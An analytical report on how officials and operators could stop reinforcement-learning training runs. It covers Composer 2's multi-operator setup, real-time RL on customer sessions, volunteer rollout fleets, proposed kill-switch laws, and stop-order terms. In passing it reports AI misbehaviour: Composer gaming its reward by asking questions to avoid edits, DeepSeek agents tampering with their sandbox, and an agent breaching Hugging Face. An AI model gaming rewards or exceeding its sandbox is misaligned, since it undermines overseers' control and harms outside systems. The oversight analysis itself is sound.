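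A fair comparison also has to allow for differences between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the scores was about 0.5 percentage points or less with 32 billion parameters, and about 0.7 to 1.0 with 7 billion. If the scores of an interrupted run and an uninterrupted run each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A gap of up to 1.4 points could easily be chance, so a single pair of runs can't detect slight harm from the interruption.

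Normal-looking scores are also weak evidence that a run resumed correctly. Gou and Lu injected faults, such as wrong rewards, into the data passing between environments and a trainer in small robot-control tasks. When a fault affected only some of the values it could reach, comparing final returns with those of ten normal runs caught at most 21% of the faulty runs. Nearly all of those runs ended with different weights from a normal run with the same seed, but their policies usually performed about as well.

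Comparing the environment's and trainer's records step by step caught every fault in the data passed between them and added a median of 3% to training time in one task. After a restart, an operator could similarly check that the restored tokens, rewards and weights match the saved ones, without waiting for a learning curve.

Those records also need to show where the resumed run came from, because step numbers can repeat after a return to an earlier checkpoint. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system that records each resumed run's parent run and starting checkpoint. The resumed run's history includes the parent's steps only up to that checkpoint, which separates abandoned updates from those that shaped the current weights.

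## Where a run begins and ends, and what a stop order must specify

An engineer who stops a run usually knows which machines are part of it, but an official who orders a stop has to describe those machines in writing. That is difficult if several companies operate them, if customers generate the rollouts by using a product, or if volunteers own some of them.

### Composer 2: one run, several operators

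Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, trained its model Composer 2 with GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes four separate services, for training, environments, inference and evaluations. An outside company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference engines on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each update, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, and each cluster downloaded them, so the clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer.

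Several organizations could therefore interrupt the run, with different effects:

| Who acts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, at the trainer | learning, at once; new tasks too, if the scheduling software also stops | rollouts in progress |
| Cursor, at the sandbox platform | the model's commands | training on finished rollouts; text generation, until the model needs a tool |
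| Fireworks AI | generation of rollouts | training on finished rollouts; commands already running in sandboxes |
| Whoever controls the storage account | delivery of new policy versions | generation with the last version delivered; training on increasingly old rollouts |

If an official ordered only Fireworks AI to stop, the trainer would probably handle it like an ordinary outage. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes many partial or full outages of the other services that didn't end the training job. The trainer would use up its finished rollouts, wait, and resume training when the engines came back. Closing only the European clusters would slow the run without stopping it.

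Cursor's sandbox platform, Anyrun, also runs the cloud agents that Cursor sells to customers, so shutting down the whole platform would interrupt those agents. Each Anyrun cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, and a stop order would need a way to identify the ones that belong to the run. Cutting off those sandboxes' internet access may be easier, because all their internet traffic passes through one proxy service that enforces rules on individual requests.

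An order to stop all generation would also end evaluations, which a regulator worried about a model may want to continue. During training, Cursor automatically moved GPUs to a separate deployment to test selected policy versions, and it ran its main coding benchmark on Anyrun. From outside, such tests look much like training rollouts because the same model writes code in the same kind of sandbox, but the trainer doesn't use the results to update the model.

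### Why a chain of differences needs its starting copy

Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so a full copy at 16 bits per weight takes about 2.08 TB. Cursor avoided sending that much at every step by uploading only the difference from the previous version, which came to a few gigabytes. At 5 GB, for example, the difference is about 400 times smaller than the full copy. In the simplest form of this method, an engine calculates version *n* of the weights as

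*W*ₙ = *W*₀ + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

where *W*₀ is the starting copy and each *d* is the change made by one update. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and the first three changes are −0.01, 0 and +0.03. The engine gets 0.52. Without the starting copy, it would know only that the weight had risen by 0.02. A missing link also spoils everything after it. If the third change is lost, the engine gets 0.49, and its value for that weight will be 0.03 too low in every later version.

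An operator who preserves only the stored differences may therefore have saved nothing usable, so a stop order should require saving one complete copy of the final version. Deleting the differences wouldn't erase the model, because every running engine already holds a complete copy of its current version.

The differences also have to be added to the right starting copy. Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, but Cursor trained it further on code before reinforcement learning began. So adding the differences to the public Kimi weights would produce a model that Cursor never trained.

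### Where the run begins

Composer 2's history also makes it hard to say when its training started. Moonshot trained the original model. Cursor then continued pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, extended the length of text the model could handle, fine-tuned it on coding tasks, and finally began reinforcement learning. An order to stop "the training of Composer 2" could refer to the reinforcement learning alone or to all of Cursor's work.

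One solution is to define the run by descent, so that the order covers any weights produced by further training from a named checkpoint. A developer then couldn't get around the order by restarting the run under a new name. The checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started is a much better one to name than Kimi K2.5 itself, because an order naming Kimi K2.5 would cover every model that any developer had built from those public weights.

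If a stop order covers only weights descended from the named checkpoint, a developer could still train a different model on the run's saved rollouts. That model would learn from the same attempts, but its weights wouldn't descend from the checkpoint. The order would have to restrict the use of the rollouts separately.

### When customers generate the rollouts

Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' use of the product, which it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

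1. Customers work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts the customers' responses into rewards.
3. The trainer updates the weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version and deploys it if there are no significant regressions.

At that pace, Cursor can release four or five versions a day. If an operator stops the trainer, customers can keep using the latest deployed version. Stopping every rollout would mean shutting down Composer for everyone, because any customer's session might supply training data. Cursor could also leave the product running and turn off the software that collects the responses, so the trainer would get no new data.

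No one can tell from a session alone whether it is part of training, because that depends on what Cursor does with the data afterward. Cursor also doesn't control the environment. In a simulated task, the operator can freeze the sandbox or restore a snapshot, but here the model may be editing files on a customer's own computer.

A stop may only delay the learning if Cursor keeps collecting data. In two weeks, it would collect enough for

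14 × 24 / 5 ≈ 67

ordinary cycles, all generated by one version of the model. Only the first update after the restart would use data from exactly the version it was changing. Jackson and colleagues try to stay close to that condition because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimizing some behaviors. But they also say that the method needs large batches, so the extra data could still be valuable. An order meant to prevent learning, rather than postpone it, has to say whether the company may train on sessions from the stop period.

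The order also needs separate limits on training and deployment. When it arrives, customers may be using one version while a newer one is still being tested. Halting the trainer prevents a third version but doesn't determine whether Cursor may release the one being tested.

Halting the trainer also doesn't fix bad behavior that customers already see. Composer once learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward. If someone had stopped the trainer just before that correction, customers would have kept the faulty version unless Cursor restored an earlier one.

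### Volunteer machines

In a decentralized run, the organizer doesn't own the rollout fleet. For example, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 2025, using rollouts from contributors' machines. The organizer can halt the trainer, refuse new rollouts and stop distributing weights, but it can't shut down the contributors' machines, which hold copies of the policy. A contributor could keep generating text with their copy or use it to start another training run.

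An order to stop every part of the run would have to reach all the contributors, who may be anonymous and live in many countries. An order to the organizer is far more practical, because rollouts don't change the model until the trainer uses them to update it. This works only if one organization controls the trainer. If contributors also computed the updates together, officials would have to look for something else the machines shared, such as a coordinating server, and there might not be one.

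### What the proposals would let governments stop

Proposals from 2026 differ in whether they would let a government stop training, deployment or both. In the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security power over large AI systems after certain serious incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23 and that it was still in committee in late November.

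The version of the bill on Lieu's website, dated July 13, would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary could order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which might include any of these measures. The bill doesn't mention stopping training. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could argue that a training stop was proportionate, but a company would have good grounds to challenge that reading.

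Generating rollouts for a reinforcement-learning run is inference, so an order to stop inference might require the company to halt the rollout fleet while the trainer kept learning from rollouts already in the buffer.

The bill would probably not apply to a new model during its first training run. It covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, although a model that learns from live use could qualify.

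Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count either. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. An ordinary training rollout is harder to classify, because the bill defines red-teaming as a search for a system's flaws and most training rollouts are meant to improve the model.

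A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), and the government would verify the stop through audits or inspections. For a training run, the order should require a full checkpoint, not just the weights. The company would have 48 hours to request reconsideration and the Secretary would have five days to respond, and the order would stay in force during that time. A mistaken stop could therefore last a week before the Secretary reversed it, long enough to lose unfinished rollouts if nobody had saved their sandboxes.

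California's plan covers more stages of a model's development. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The plan would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement doesn't define what a shutdown would include. CalMatters' headline, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), presents it as a power over releases, but a shutdown order could also be read to cover training. The rules were not yet law when Wolffe reported, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026), that the governor planned an order to help agencies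 prepare for them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the clearest proposal for power over training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for federal rules on testing and on the pace of development. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the plan would let government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. It would also require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

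Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much stronger model can help improve the next one. Parekh puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days and describes a voluntary 14-day wait at Anthropic that starts after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Such a rule needs a clear definition of when training ends. A company on Cursor's five-hour schedule could release about 67 versions in 14 days, and if each one restarted the wait, it would never end. If small updates never triggered a wait, many of them could add up to a much stronger model without one.

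Anthropic has also delayed its next pretraining run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Delaying a run that hasn't begun is much simpler than stopping one midway, because the run has no rollouts, sandboxes or optimizer state to preserve.

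### A suspension of access in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's frontier model Fable went offline under pressure from the Trump administration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* describes the episode as a pause in deployment. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. That condition concerned what users could do with the model and didn't require Anthropic to stop training.

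*Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reported uncertainty about the government's legal authority for the suspension. Months later, in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration hadn't published its framework for frontier models and that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

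Suspending customers' access to a model would not affect learning in most training runs, but in real-time RL it would cut off new rollouts, because customers supply them. If the government suspended access to Composer, Cursor could train only on the sessions it had already collected.

### Whether generating rollouts counts as training

The answer differs among the measures:

| Measure | Training | Deployment | Generating rollouts |
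|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | not mentioned | yes | counts as inference, if the system is covered |
| California's plan | testing yes; shutdown unclear | yes | not specified |
| Amodei's proposal | yes | yes | probably, as training or internal use |
| June 2026 suspension | no sign that it was covered | yes | only if customers supplied the rollouts |

The EU's AI Act offers a useful comparison, although its rule is for measuring training, not stopping it. The act uses the amount of computation spent on training to help decide which models face its strictest duties. Recital 111, an explanatory passage, includes synthetic data generation in that total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. Rollouts fit the description of synthetic data well, since the model generates them as training data.

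Leaving out the rollout fleet would badly understate the size of many runs. In Reflection's run, counting only the trainer would miss roughly four-fifths of the GPUs in the two fleets. But the recital refers to work done before deployment, so it is unclear how to count sessions with paying customers.

A stop order shouldn't rely on the word "training" alone. The word could mean only changing the weights, so the rollout fleet could continue. It could also mean everything done to improve the model, which for Composer could include serving customers. Listing the permitted and prohibited activities is clearer.

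### What the order would have to state

The Miles run is small enough for a specific example. An order to stop all of it, while keeping the option of a faithful restart, might include these terms:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Parts covered | every machine that trains or runs weights descended from the named starting checkpoint, including replacement machines |
| Last update | the trainer may finish an update if it already has the full batch; it may not start another |
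| Saving | one full checkpoint within 30 minutes, with the buffer and unfinished rollouts; no deletion of earlier copies |
| Generation | the engines freeze within five minutes and accept no new tasks |
| Grading | attempts that have already finished may receive grades for one hour, from the current grader only |
| Sandboxes | freeze them, save them, block outside connections and suspend their expiry timers |
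| Recovery software | off before anything else stops |
| Stored data | no use of the weights or rollouts to train another model |
| Proof | the final version number, a checksum of its weights and logs from each service |
| Restart | who can approve it, from which checkpoint, and with what changes |

The rule about finishing the current update needs careful wording because a trainer often spends most of a step waiting for rollouts. Finishing an update would normally take less than five minutes in the Miles run, but each update took about 2.8 hours in Alibaba's comparison run with fixed fleets. If waiting counted as part of the update, the company could keep generating rollouts for hours to complete the batch. Allowing the last update only if the trainer already has the full batch prevents this.

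A version number identifies the last permitted model better than a clock time alone, because clocks on different machines may disagree. Version numbers can repeat after a restart, so the order should also require a checksum of the weights. In a run like Composer 2's, the operator should compute the checksum from a complete copy of the weights rather than from the latest difference.

Grading doesn't change the policy, and finishing it before the stop avoids leaving groups partly graded. But some graders run code the model wrote. If officials are worried about what that code might do, the operator should save the attempt and its sandbox and postpone grading.

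An order to switch off recovery software must cover every company involved. Cursor kept standby machines to replace failed ones in its trainer, and an inference supplier may have its own software for restarting engines. If only Cursor received the order, the supplier's software might restart the engines. If only the supplier received it, the trainer would keep waiting for the engines to return.

The best sequence depends on the reason for the stop. If nothing is urgent, the operator can turn off recovery, stop new tasks, let the trainer finish its update and save everything. If the model is attacking an outside system, the operator should immediately block the sandboxes' outside connections and freeze the engines and sandboxes, even if some rollouts cannot be resumed.

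### The case for stopping only the trainer

Stopping only the trainer prevents new policy versions, provided nobody rebuilds it elsewhere. It also affects fewer people than stopping both fleets. Composer's customers could keep working, evaluators could keep testing the current model, and officials wouldn't need to reach every volunteer in a decentralized run.

In systems that limit staleness, the rollout fleet would soon run out of permitted work anyway, so a broader order would make little difference once the last rollouts finished.

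A narrow order can also be much cheaper. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, leaving Reflection's 8,576 rollout GPUs idle would cost

8,576 × $2 × 24 ≈ $412,000 a day

An order that stops only the trainer lets the company use the trainer's GPUs for other work. A broader order could also allow this if it banned using the model rather than the machines, but the company would first have to save the unfinished rollouts.

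### The case for stopping more of the run

The main reason for a wider order is that the current model can keep acting after learning stops. When DeepSeek's agents tampered with their sandbox platform, for example, they could have continued even if learning had stopped. The rollout fleet could also keep generating attempts for use after a restart or for training another model.

A wider order may also be easier to check. If every GPU in the run must be idle, an inspector can treat any sustained activity as a possible violation. Under an order that stops only the trainer, thousands of GPUs may be busy for legitimate reasons, and some of them could be computing updates. Alibaba's system can switch machines from generation to training in seconds, so inspecting the original trainer wouldn't show whether training had stopped. The inspector would need logs from the whole run or regular comparisons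 of the weights.

Stopping the trainer is usually the better choice when the concern is how capable the next version might be, as long as the order also prohibits rebuilding the trainer and using the weights or rollouts elsewhere. If the concern is what the current version is doing, the engines and sandboxes have to stop too. For a product like Composer, that would cut off every customer, but an official could instead require Cursor to halt training and return customers to an earlier version without the problem. The *AI Kill Switch Act* already lists returning to an earlier version among the measures regulators should consider.
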